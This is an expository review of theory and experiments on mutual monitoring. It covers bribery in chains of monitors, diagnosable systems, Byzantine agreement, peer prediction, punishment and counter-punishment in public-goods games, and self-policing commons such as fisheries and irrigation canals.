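If monitor 1 makes an accusation, a new person, monitor 2, investigates whether monitor 1 had evidence for it. If monitor 2 then accuses monitor 1 of making it up, monitor 2 receives a reward, monitor 1 pays a fine, and monitor 3 investigates monitor 2. This continues until somebody reports finding nothing. Investigations are imperfect, so a monitor who lied sometimes escapes.

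Suppose monitor 2 discovers that monitor 1 lied, and the fine for lying is $200. Monitor 1 would pay up to $200 to keep the discovery quiet. If monitor 2's reward for revealing it is only $150, a bribe of, say, $175 would leave them both better off. The reward for exposing someone must therefore be at least as large as the fine that person would pay.

But large rewards tempt monitors to invent accusations. If monitor 2 can collect $200 for a false accusation, and an honest monitor 3 would detect the lie half the time, then the fine for lying must be at least $400. Monitor 2 would pay up to $400 to silence monitor 3, so monitor 3's reward must also be at least $400. The same reasoning applies to each later monitor, so the rewards and fines at least double at each step.

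| Monitor | Smallest reward for an accusation | Smallest fine for a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 |
| 2 | $200 | $400 |
| 3 | $400 | $800 |
| 10 | $51,200 | $102,400 |
| 20 | about $52 million | about $105 million |
| 30 | about $54 billion | about $107 billion |

In general, let *R*ₙ be monitor *n*'s reward, *P*ₙ the fine for monitor *n*, and *q* the probability that the next monitor accuses monitor *n* after a lie. Preventing bribes requires *R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ, and preventing false accusations requires *R*ₙ ≤ *qP*ₙ. Together they give:

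*R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *R*ₙ/*q*

If *q* is less than 1, the rewards have to keep growing. They would grow very slowly if *q* were close to 1, which could happen if most monitors accused their predecessors without checking them. But then honest monitors, as well as liars, would almost always pay the fine.

Strulovici closes this loophole by showing that honest investigation can't become too rare. A monitor will make the effort to investigate only if the next monitor is likely enough to investigate honestly. Otherwise, the monitor does better to skip the work and invent an accusation.

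Suppose an investigation costs $10 and no reward may exceed $1,000. Then each monitor must investigate honestly at least 1% of the time. Since half of these investigations fail to catch a liar, *q* can be at most 0.995, and the rewards must grow by at least 0.5% at each step. They must also start at $10 or more to cover the cost of investigating, so after about 920 steps they would have to exceed the $1,000 limit.

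At that point nobody can pay the next monitor enough to be honest. The previous monitor then has no honest successor to fear and so no reason to investigate, and the same is true of each earlier monitor, back to monitor 1. Strulovici concludes that if monitors are selfish, detection is imperfect and rewards are limited, no monitor investigates truthfully in a chain that leaves no room for profitable bribes. Leaving room for bribes does not help, because monitors will then take bribes to hide their true discoveries, and only false accusations will become public.

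Monitor 1's behaviour depends on monitor 920, even though the case would almost certainly end long before reaching monitor 920. When Atkinson and Peijnenburg's result was applied to overseers, an overseer's influence faded quickly with distance, but that calculation gave each one a 0.60 probability of doing the job properly even under an unsound superior. Strulovici's monitors act only out of self-interest, and each can foresee that the money will run out. Real officials probably don't reason hundreds of steps ahead, so the theorem is better evidence that self-interest is not enough in principle than that a particular institution will collapse.

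It also suggests how few honest people a chain might need. Suppose everyone knows that monitor 4 is one of Hurwicz's intervenors, who investigate out of conviction and refuse bribes. Monitor 3 then has somebody to fear, and with the numbers in the table, nobody needs a reward of more than $400. This doesn't work if monitor 3 wrongly expects monitor 4 to be dishonest.

### Why the circle and the chain give different answers

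Levine and Modica find that selfish checkers can keep one another honest, and Strulovici finds that they can't, mainly because the two models allow different kinds of cheating. Levine and Modica's auditors can skip an audit, but they can't lie about the result or take a bribe to change it. If bribes were possible in the example with a punishment of 100, a member whose auditor sees a bad signal would pay up to 100 to escape. The auditor earns nothing by punishing, so even a small bribe would leave both better off. The next auditor wouldn't catch the bribe, because that auditor checks only whether the audit took place.

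Levine and Modica consider collusion, but mostly as something the whole group arranges at a costly meeting. A bribe requires only two people. For this reason, they don't let two members audit each other, but in their basic circle every auditor has the same neighbour in every round, which gives the two plenty of opportunity to talk.

Whether checkers report honestly also depends on how they are rewarded. In Strulovici's model, monitors earn money by accusing people, which gives them a reason to invent accusations, and the fines that deter this lead to larger bribes at the next step. Levine and Modica's auditors earn nothing by finding fault, so they don't have this temptation.

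The two models also differ in who gets checked. In Strulovici's main model, a monitor who reports finding nothing ends the case and faces no investigation. In the circle, any member may face an audit, including those who stayed silent. Strulovici sketches an extension in which monitors who report nothing can also face investigation. The fines still grow without limit along some path if the probability of catching a false accuser and the probability of catching someone who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 1. If both are 0.4, for example, the fines must grow by at least 25% per step. If both are 0.6, the argument no longer shows that they must grow. Good detection might therefore make even a chain work, though Strulovici doesn't prove this.

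The theorem does not cover circles, because every monitor in its chain is a new person who checks once, is checked once and leaves. Strulovici says only that Hurwicz's circle "seems vulnerable to collusion", partly because its guards have some indirect control over their own guards. This is plausible but unproven. People in a circle meet again, which makes it easier to return favours and to trust a partner in a corrupt bargain. But a guard caught taking a bribe could also lose a valuable position for good, and that threat might discourage bribes without ever-larger rewards. Neither model shows which effect is stronger.

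### Sharing power as a way to keep promises

Fear of losing a valuable position is the main incentive in Guimaraes and Sheedy's model of government. A group in power decides who rules and who gets what. Anyone, inside or outside the group, can join a rebellion to replace this arrangement. This makes collusion easy, except that rebels cannot commit to promises they will want to break after they win.

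The rulers want people to invest so that there will be more to tax, and they promise to leave investors some of the proceeds. Once people have invested, though, the rulers would rather take everything. If the rulers all agree to abandon the law, there is no higher authority to object, and investors who foresee this will not invest.

Guimaraes and Sheedy show that the rulers can make the promise believable by sharing power among more people than they will later want. Suppose a ruling council has 10 members, which is also the size that would suit them best after a seizure. They lose nothing by suspending the constitution, because all of them keep their seats. If the council has 15 members, it would shrink after a seizure and five members would lose their seats, which gives those five a selfish reason to defend the existing law.

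In this model, members who defend the existing order have a fixed fighting strength, and those who attempt a coup must exert effort to match it. If each defender has a strength of 10, the five defenders have a combined strength of 50, so each of the 10 plotters must exert an effort of 5. The plotters will leave the investors alone if each would gain less than 5 from the seizure. With a council of 20, there would be 10 defenders, and each plotter would have to exert an effort of 10.

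The additional members need not be investors or care about them. They want to keep their own seats, and the rules that protect those seats also protect the investors. Paying potential rebels to stay quiet would not be a substitute, because the money has to come from someone else, who then has more reason to rebel. In the model, sharing power is necessary and sufficient for keeping promises that the rulers would otherwise break.

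This answer to collusion is more robust than Levine and Modica's, because Guimaraes and Sheedy let any group of people conspire and still find laws that survive. But their rulers have an easier task than most checkers, since everybody can see when a government seizes property, while an inspector's bribe may leave no trace. The model is about whether anyone will resist a known abuse, and we learn little from it about how people would discover a hidden one.

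Rulers also share power with fewer people than would be best for society. Each new member of the ruling group needs the same rewards as the existing ones, or they would have reason to join a rebellion. These rewards reduce what the existing rulers receive, so they stop adding members while people are still afraid to make some worthwhile investments. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2024), in *Institutional Specialization*, argue that those in power give up the most in the first steps towards the rule of law, because each member matters less and receives less when many people already share power. This could leave some countries with the rule of law and others without it, even if they began in identical circumstances.

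Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that sharing power with the opposition makes an autocrat's promises more believable but also makes the opposition better able to use force. The opposition may then be unable to promise convincingly that it will not use its new strength to take the rest of the autocrat's power. An autocrat who expects this may refuse to share power even when refusing leads to a revolt.

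## Models of detection: what a group can find out without a trusted referee

Even checkers who want to do their job have to work out which of their colleagues to believe. Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to build machines whose parts could test one another. They modeled a group as a mix of sound and faulty members, leaving out what checkers might gain or lose, and studied how much anyone could learn from the members' reports on one another.

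### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien set out the standard model in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966) and published it in a journal the next year. A system consists of units that can test one another, and each test produces a report that the tested unit is sound or faulty. Sound units always report correctly, but faulty units may report anything, including the truth. Someone then tries to work out from all the reports which units are faulty.

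If up to *t* units may be faulty, someone reading the reports can be sure of identifying all the faulty ones only if the group has at least 2*t* + 1 units, so that most are sound. Suppose that two of four inspectors may be corrupt. A and B clear each other and accuse C and D, who clear each other and accuse A and B. These reports are equally consistent with A and B being corrupt and with C and D being corrupt.

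Each unit must also have at least *t* others testing it. If two inspectors may be corrupt and only B tests A, a corrupt B can say anything about A, and the reader cannot tell whether A is corrupt too.

*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proved that these two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. Otherwise they may not be enough. Suppose one of three inspectors may be corrupt, A and B test each other, A also tests C, and C tests nobody. Both conditions hold, since the group is large enough and everyone has a tester. But if A clears C while A and B accuse each other, nobody can tell whether A or B is lying.

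One arrangement that always works is a circle of 2*t* + 1 members in which each tests the next *t*. Five inspectors who each test the next two can expose any two corrupt colleagues with 10 checks, instead of the 20 needed for everyone to test everyone else.

### The circle of three

Suppose that A tests B, B tests C, C tests A, and at most one of them is corrupt. This circle meets all the conditions. It can produce the following reports:

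| Who is corrupt | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Clears | Clears | Clears |
| A | Either | Clears | Accuses |
| B | Accuses | Either | Clears |
| C | Clears | Accuses | Either |

Since "either" covers two possibilities, the table contains seven sets of reports. Each set fits only one row, so the reader can always name the culprit. For example, if B clears C and C accuses A, the culprit is A, whatever A says about B.

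Now suppose that B and C are both corrupt. A, who is honest, accuses B. B clears C, and C accuses A. The same reports could arise if A were the only corrupt inspector, so the reader convicts A, the only honest one.

B and C have to choose their lies carefully to hide that there is more than one culprit. If C clears A, the reader convicts B and misses C. But if B accuses C and C accuses A, all three stand accused, which can't happen with a single culprit, so the reader learns that the fault bound was wrong. The reports can never prove that the bound is right, though, because three corrupt inspectors who clear one another produce the same reports as three honest ones.

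*The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) still uses this model. It shows that two explanations can be told apart exactly when someone who is sound under both tests someone who is faulty under only one. In the circle, if one explanation is that A is corrupt and the other is that B and C are, no inspector is sound under both. A fourth inspector who tested A could separate these two explanations, but would add new ones in which the fourth inspector is corrupt. The limit on how many inspectors can be corrupt has to come from outside the circle, for example from tests with planted faults.

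### Large groups

Identifying every corrupt member of a large group takes many checks. If 500 of 1,001 inspectors may be corrupt, each needs 500 testers, for a total of 500,500 checks. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, asked what happens if we settle for identifying almost everyone. They had in mind networks such as government agencies, European banks or the hospitals in a region.

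They found that each member then needs only a fixed number of checkers, however large the group, provided that most members are honest and the checks are well spread. "Well spread" means roughly that no sizeable part of the network has few links to the rest.

The method is simplest when neighbours check each other and honest members have a comfortable majority. The reader first puts members who clear each other into clusters. Everyone in a cluster must be of the same type, because honest members never clear corrupt ones. If the checks are well spread, one cluster will contain more than half of the group, so its members must be honest. Their reports then settle the status of nearly everyone else. If honest members have only a bare majority, the reports still contain the answer, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computing.

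When too many of the checks involve one member, a few corrupt members can make it impossible to identify any honest ones. For example, suppose a chief inspector checks 20 local inspectors, and each of them checks only the chief. The chief and one local inspector are corrupt. The chief accuses everyone, and everyone accuses the chief. Nineteen of the 21 are honest, but someone reading the reports can't be certain which, because all the local inspectors have made the same report and received the same accusation.

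Alon and colleagues prove that this can happen in any large network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, which includes every tree-shaped hierarchy. The result is only about certainty. A reader who picks one of the 20 local inspectors at random will still find an honest one 95% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes.

Long one-way circles are weak too. Preparata and colleagues asked how many members such a circle needs for the reader to identify at least one faulty member, who can then be replaced before the next round of tests. A circle of 21 is enough for up to seven faulty members, or a third of the group. By the same formula, a circle of 100 can handle up to 17, and a circle of 10,000 only 197, or less than 2%.

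Institutions rarely get to design their network of checks from scratch, so *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2018) studies networks that already exist. Each network has a smallest number of corrupt members that can stop a reader of the members' reports from being sure of even one honest member. If no more than half that number are corrupt, a fast procedure will find an honest member. Working out whom to corrupt is much harder in general, assuming the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about networks.

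But real conspirators may not need to solve the general problem. Jin and colleagues give the example of a corrupt triangle of president, congress and houses that nobody outside it can audit. They also point out that honest auditors make mistakes, and that their model relies on an honest central agency that sees every report.

### When members hear different stories

That central agency is a stopping point. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* that the model from the 1960s also has one, and they credit Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy with removing it in 1984. In the 1984 model, units collect test results from one another, and each sound unit works out for itself which units are faulty.

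An overseer who works from reports is easier to check than most, because anyone with the same reports can repeat the reasoning. But when members collect the reports themselves, a corrupt member may tell different things to different members.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how much harder it is for a group to agree when some of its members are traitors. In the paper, generals camped around a city communicate by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. A commander orders an attack or a retreat. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander gave.

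Three people cannot guarantee this if one may be a traitor. Suppose inspector A phones B and C to say whether they should close a restaurant. B hears "close it" from A, but C tells B that A said to leave it open. B cannot tell whether A told them different things or C is lying about the call.

A fourth inspector, D, solves the problem. A phones the other three, who then tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If A says "close it" to everyone and D lies about it, B and C have each still heard "close it" twice and "leave it open" once. If A is the liar and tells B and C to close the restaurant but D to leave it open, all three hear "close it" twice and "leave it open" once, so they make the same decision, though it may be a bad one.

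In general, a group whose members can only talk needs at least 3*t* + 1 people to cope with *t* traitors. A group of 100 can therefore cope with 33 traitors, compared with 49 when one honest reader sees every report.

Signatures remove this limit because they make the notes recheckable evidence. If A has to sign its notes, B and C can show them to each other. Two conflicting notes with A's signature expose A, and C can't invent a note that A never signed. Lamport and colleagues prove that loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are, as long as nobody can forge a loyal member's signature.

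However, agreement doesn't make the message true. Lamport and colleagues note that if a computer with several processors has a broken sensor, their method guarantees only that all the working processors use the same reading, which may be meaningless. Similarly, three honest inspectors who share one broken thermometer will agree on the wrong temperature. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sensors for important readings.

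### Errors with a shared cause

A little arithmetic shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of dangerous kitchens. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same kitchen is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that in 30% of kitchens they all rely on the same page of the same manual, so they are either all right or all wrong. Each still misses 10% of kitchens overall. In the other 70%, they judge independently. The chance that all three miss a kitchen is then:

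0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307, or about 3%

Out of 10,000 dangerous kitchens, about 307 instead of 10 would get past all three inspectors, although each inspector is just as good as before.

A fourth inspector with the same manual would reduce the share of faults missed only from 3.07% to 3.007%, and adding more inspectors who share the manual could never bring it below 3%. Two fully independent inspectors would miss only 1%. Researchers can measure how much checkers' misses overlap by giving several checkers the same known faults, as some have done with AI models.

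Shared causes also make fault bounds less safe. Suppose each of the three inspectors has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the probability that two or more are corrupt, which would defeat the circle, is 2.8%. Now suppose that 30% of the time a common cause determines whether all three are corrupt or none are, such as a restaurant chain that bribes either the whole office or nobody. If each inspector's overall chance of being corrupt is still 10%, the probability that two or more are corrupt rises to about 5%.

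The contrast is greater in a large group. If each of 101 inspectors has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, a corrupt majority is practically impossible. With the common cause, the probability is still about 3%. A large group therefore protects well against separate failures but only a little against a cause that affects everyone.

### Paying checkers to predict one another

Sometimes nobody can plant a fault or look up the right answer, as when judging the quality of a research proposal. One response is to rate the raters, as the news site Slashdot did by letting some users rate other users' ratings of comments. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, object that this only moves the problem up one level, which is the same regress that arises with overseers.

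One proposal, peer prediction, pays checkers by comparing their reports. Simply paying them to agree would not work. Suppose half of all kitchens are well run. A well-run kitchen looks clean on 85% of visits, and a badly run one on 45%. Inspector A finds a kitchen dirty, and inspector B will visit it on another day. A now suspects that the kitchen is badly run, but the chance that B will find it clean is still 54%. If A's pay depends on matching B's report, A has an incentive to lie and report that the kitchen was clean.

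In peer prediction, the organiser turns A's report into a forecast of B's and pays A according to how good the forecast was. If A reports "dirty", the forecast is a 54% chance that B will report "clean". If A reports "clean", it is 71%. One suitable payment is $15 plus $10 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to B's actual report:

| A's report | Forecast that B reports "clean" | A's pay if B reports "clean" | A's pay if B reports "dirty" |
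|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 71% | $11.58 | $2.62 |
| "Dirty" | 54% | $8.84 | $7.23 |

If B is honest, A expects $8.10 for truthfully reporting a dirty kitchen and $7.46 for lying about it. If the kitchen A saw was clean, A expects $8.98 for telling the truth and $8.37 for lying. A doesn't need to calculate these amounts, only to trust the organiser to do it properly.

The calculation assumes that B is honest. If B reports "clean" about every kitchen without visiting any, A earns $11.58 by doing the same and only $8.84 by reporting "dirty". Everyone reporting "clean" every time is therefore also an equilibrium. Economists call it uninformative, because the reports don't depend on the condition of the kitchens. With these payments, it also pays more than honesty, which earns each inspector about $8.67 on average.

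Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found that truth-telling is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction, but that a small change to the method can generally make it so. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which uninformative equilibria still exist but pay almost everyone nothing. Both methods give checkers a reason to be honest if they expect their colleagues to be honest, but neither gives much help to an honest inspector in an office where everyone else has already settled on reporting "clean".

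People do find these other equilibria in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played the game repeatedly in real time and managed to coordinate their reports. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), another practical obstacle is that the organiser of a standard scheme must already know the starting probabilities, such as the share of kitchens that are well run.

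Shared errors are a problem even when everyone is honest. Peer prediction rewards inspector A for anything that helps predict inspector B's report, whether or not it has to do with the truth. If both inspectors use a manual that gives the wrong fridge temperature, A will earn more by following the manual than by correcting it.

### Evidence that runs out

Peer prediction also needs at least two people who can examine the same thing. In a 2020 paper, Strulovici studies what happens when each examination uses up some of the evidence.

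The main example is a drug test in sport. An athlete gives two blood samples. One laboratory tests the first, and if it finds a banned substance, another laboratory tests the second. Suppose neither laboratory cares about the truth. No blood remains after the second test to prove the second laboratory wrong, so it can report a positive result if that would bring it publicity, or a negative one if a sports federation is pressing for that. If it has nothing to gain either way, it has no reason to pay for the test. In each case, its report doesn't depend on what is in the blood.

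The first laboratory can foresee this. Rewarding it for matching the second laboratory's report would not make it honest, because that report will not depend on the truth. The first laboratory therefore has no reason to test its sample properly either.

Strulovici proves that the problem does not go away with more evidence. In the model, investigators arrive one after another. Each can make the effort to look for a piece of evidence, and then makes a public report. Their rewards and punishments can depend in any way on everybody's reports, and we can assume perfect enforcement. If each piece of evidence can be used only once and the number of pieces has a known limit, no investigator who is indifferent to the truth will ever look for any.

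This holds even with 1,000 blood samples. An investigator will test one only if somebody may later test another, and that person needs a possible successor for the same reason. If investigators did test samples, they would sometimes reach the last one, and whoever tested it would have no successor and so no reason to be honest. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier investigator, back to the first, so nobody tests any samples. Levine and Modica's auditors stop auditing for a similar reason when they know which round is the last.

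Recheckable evidence avoids this. People can check a mathematical proof, by hand or by computer, as often as they like, and physicists can always measure another electron's mass. Strulovici shows that suitable rewards for reports supported by later findings can then make investigators honest, even if they don't care about the truth.

For example, suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely at first. Anyone can take a new measurement, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The case closes when one answer is three reports ahead, and the first investigator wins $100 if that is the answer they reported. If later investigators are honest, the first wins about 81% of the time by measuring and reporting the result, but only about 53% of the time by guessing. Measuring is therefore worth about $28, so a selfish investigator will do it if it costs less than that.

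Later investigators need different payments. Someone who arrives when one answer is two reports ahead could close the case and win the $100 by agreeing, without measuring anything. Strulovici solves this by making the payments depend on how surprising a report is. A report that goes against the current view brings a large reward if later findings confirm it and only a mild punishment if they don't. With large enough rewards and punishments, the group can get as close to certainty as it wants.

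It can be enough for investigators to always have a reasonable chance of finding more evidence, however much they have already found, even if the supply is not endless.

The impossibility result also depends on nobody caring about the truth, on the truth never coming out by itself, and on investigators working one after another. Changing any of these can help. If people believe that the second laboratory is honest, they can reward or punish the first based on the second's report. Even a 10% chance that the second is honest may be enough, if those rewards and punishments are about ten times as large.

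The two laboratories could also test their samples at the same time and receive a reward if their results match. This resembles peer prediction and has the same weakness, which is that the laboratories can agree on a result without testing anything. Somebody must also run the scheme, and an organiser who wants a particular result can secretly tell both laboratories what to report. Strulovici concludes that the organiser would need monitoring too.

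Recheckable evidence can still mislead everyone who checks it. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes over 15 years and took her for a serial killer. She worked in the factory that made the cotton swabs the police used to collect DNA. Any number of honest laboratories could have retested those swabs and agreed that the DNA was hers.

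## Experiments and field studies with groups that police themselves

The auditors in Levine and Modica's model stop checking one another once they know which round is the last, but real people often continue. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) told students how many rounds they would play and charged them for every punishment, and the students still punished one another.

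The 112 students played a public-goods game, in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens. If one free rider keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing.

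Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what everyone had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. The first punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

When the same four people stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without. Other students changed groups at random after every round, so a punisher was unlikely to benefit if the target behaved better later. They still contributed an average of 12.3 tokens in the last round with punishment, compared with 1.9 without. Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders,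 a motive that models of selfish checkers leave out.

But the game made checking easy. A computer showed every contribution accurately and for free, so players only had to punish, not detect. They also never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge.

Punishment also costs both sides money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, in groups of 2 to 20. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything. In a second wave, which repeated each version 8 to 12 times, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

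The effects varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment reduced earnings by 44% in one version and raised them by 29% in another. The best predictor of its effect was whether the players could talk to one another. The rise in contributions is less surprising, since *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of the research, cites two meta-analyses which found that punishment or rewards can increase cooperation.

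### When the punished can hit back

Outside the laboratory, people often know who reported them. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players find out who had punished them and retaliate. Players retaliated against only about a quarter of punishments, but the threat made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than they did with no punishment at all.

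An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), shows how much retaliation reduced contributions among strangers in groups of four. In the last round, they contributed an average of 1.8 tokens out of 20 without punishment, 3.1 with punishment and retaliation, and 9.3 in a comparison session with punishment but no retaliation.

A more recent experiment, described in Kamei and Tabero's *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (2025), had similar results. It involved 336 students, some of whom decided alone and others in teams of three. When retaliation was possible, punishment raised contributions so little that the increase could have been due to chance. Players who had punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished high contributors. The teams discussed their decisions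 by chat, and their messages suggest that they retaliated out of emotion, while Nikiforakis thought that calculation also played a part.

Fear of retaliation may explain why some players punish the most generous members of their group. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no such punishment in the first round when players could punish in several rounds. They take this as a sign that, in ordinary games with only one round of punishment, people who punish cooperators are mostly retaliating in advance for punishment they expect to receive.

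Talking seems to help groups cooperate. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players kept the same labels throughout the game, so they could recognise one another. They contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate.

Years before Fehr and Gächter's experiment, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talking alone, fines alone, and both together. Players shared a resource that each was tempted to overuse, like a fishing ground. The same people played repeatedly without knowing which round would be the last. Players who could fine one another but not talk wasted much of their gains on fines. Those who could first talk and agree on their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

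### Punishing people who fail to punish

In a circle of checkers, members must also act against a colleague who fails to punish a free rider. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, tested whether people do this. They put 120 students in fixed groups of four for 20 periods. In most versions, players could punish again after the first round of punishment, and the versions differed in what players knew at that point.

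| Rounds of punishment per period | What players knew before punishing again | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does not apply | 15.5 |
| Two | How others had punished one another, but not who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Two | Everything | 10.6 |
| Two | Only who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Five | Everything | 9.9 |

Players punished colleagues who had punished others less than average. The opportunity to do so raised contributions by 0.7 tokens where players could not see who had punished them and by 3.4 where they could, but with six groups in each version, neither difference was statistically significant. The opportunity for revenge lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens where players could not see how others had punished one another and by 5.6 where they could. Both differences were significant.

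More rounds of checking made things worse. With five rounds of punishment, players earned less on average than the 20 tokens they would have had if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody. Hiding the punishers' names helped, but players still wanted revenge. They seemed to guess that whoever had punished others most had also punished them, and they punished that player in return.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, in which players saw whether the others tended to punish high or low contributors, but not which players they had punished. Those who punished high contributors received the most punishment. But those who punished low contributors also received more than those who did not, and mutual checking needs the opposite. The second round of punishment still raised contributions and earnings, apparently by restraining abusive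 punishers, since it gave those who punished too little no reason to do more.

### One-way circles and hired guns

A few experiments have limited whom each player can watch and punish. DeAngelo and Gee (2018), in *Peers or Police?*, review the conflicting results. In a 2007 study by Carpenter, contributions were lowest in a one-way circle, where each player can watch only one neighbour. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues found higher contributions in the same circle than in a full web, where everyone can watch everyone. When players could watch the neighbours on both sides, two studies found no difference in contributions from the full web. The shape of the network alone therefore doesn't seem to determine how well a group polices itself.

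A group can instead appoint someone to punish. In *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012), groups of four could pay $2 for a punisher who fined only the lowest contributor. Each player had five tokens, worth $3 each if kept or $2 to every member if contributed. The fine left the lowest contributor $3 worse off than the second lowest. For example, if the players contributed 5, 4, 3 and 1 tokens, the player who gave 1 would keep $6 more than the player who gave 3, but would be fined $9. Everyone therefore wants to give slightly more than the lowest contributor, and the only stable outcome is for all four to give everything.

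Groups hired the punisher 85% of the time when they had no other way to punish, and 72% of the time when they could also punish one another. The costs below include the fee, the fines and what players spent on punishing.

| First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Contribution (out of 5) | Cost per player | Earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
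| No punishment | Option to hire | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and option to hire | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |

The hired punisher was clearly cheaper. Contributions under the two arrangements were almost equal in groups that had started without punishment, but were much higher with the hired punisher in groups that had started by punishing one another. Players mostly stopped punishing one another once they had hired someone to do it. Peer punishment may need time to work, however. In the groups that had started without punishment, its results were nearly as good as the hired punisher's by the last five rounds.

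The comparison isn't fair on abuse of power, because the hired punisher was a computer that followed a fixed rule and could not take bribes or settle scores. Andreoni and Gee point this out and suggest that a human punisher might need to be fairly weak. The experiment shows how much a group can gain from an honest overseer, but it doesn't test how to keep an overseer honest.

Experiments with human punishers give mixed results. DeAngelo and Gee cite one by O'Gorman and colleagues in which a single player could punish everyone. Contributions were about the same as in a full web, and earnings were higher. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* pools four experiments with 3,099 participants, in which people decided whether to split $20 evenly with somebody else while a third person could punish them. They were less likely to split it evenly when the punisher earned money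 by punishing. The rewards for accusations that Strulovici's monitors need might therefore weaken the cooperation the monitors are supposed to protect.

A central overseer also needs funding. In DeAngelo and Gee's experiment, groups of four either had a common agency to detect free riders, or each player could check one neighbour in a one-way circle. Contributions were similar under the two systems when detection was automatic. When players had to pay for detection, contributions fell further with the agency. Free riders would pay to expose a neighbour, but not to fund an agency that would expose them too. Andreoni and Gee's groups may have avoided this problem because any two of the four players could pay the whole fee.

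Peers may also see more than an agency does. DeAngelo and Gee cite research by Karstedt-Henke on juvenile crime, which found that for every offence the police detected, parents detected at least four, teachers two and friends more than five. These figures don't measure how often they acted on what they detected.

### Fisheries, canals and a law firm

Some communities have policed themselves for generations. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* was partly a response to reports of fishers, irrigators and herders who monitor one another and punish those who break their agreements, without an outside authority. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to fish. They made a list of sites, drew lots for them, and moved one site along each day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Anyone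 who took another fisher's site would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to object.

Many irrigation systems work similarly. Farmers take turns opening their gates to the canal, and the next farmer in line waits nearby to make sure the farmer before them closes theirs on time. Detecting violations takes almost no extra effort, because people do it while looking after their own fish or water. These people also benefit from what they find, unlike Levine and Modica's auditors.

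Ostrom compared communities that had long managed a shared resource with others that had failed, and looked for what the successful ones had in common. One of the conditions she found that bears directly on who checks the checkers is graduated sanctions, where a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. Small penalties may give offenders less reason for the revenge that did so much damage in the experiments.

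The other condition is that monitors either use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. A village can dismiss a canal guard who takes bribes, and the farmers will notice if their fields are dry. The guard and the farmers therefore check each other, much as Hurwicz's voters check the officials who police them. These communities combine a hired punisher with mutual checking, while the laboratory experiments mostly treat the two as alternatives.

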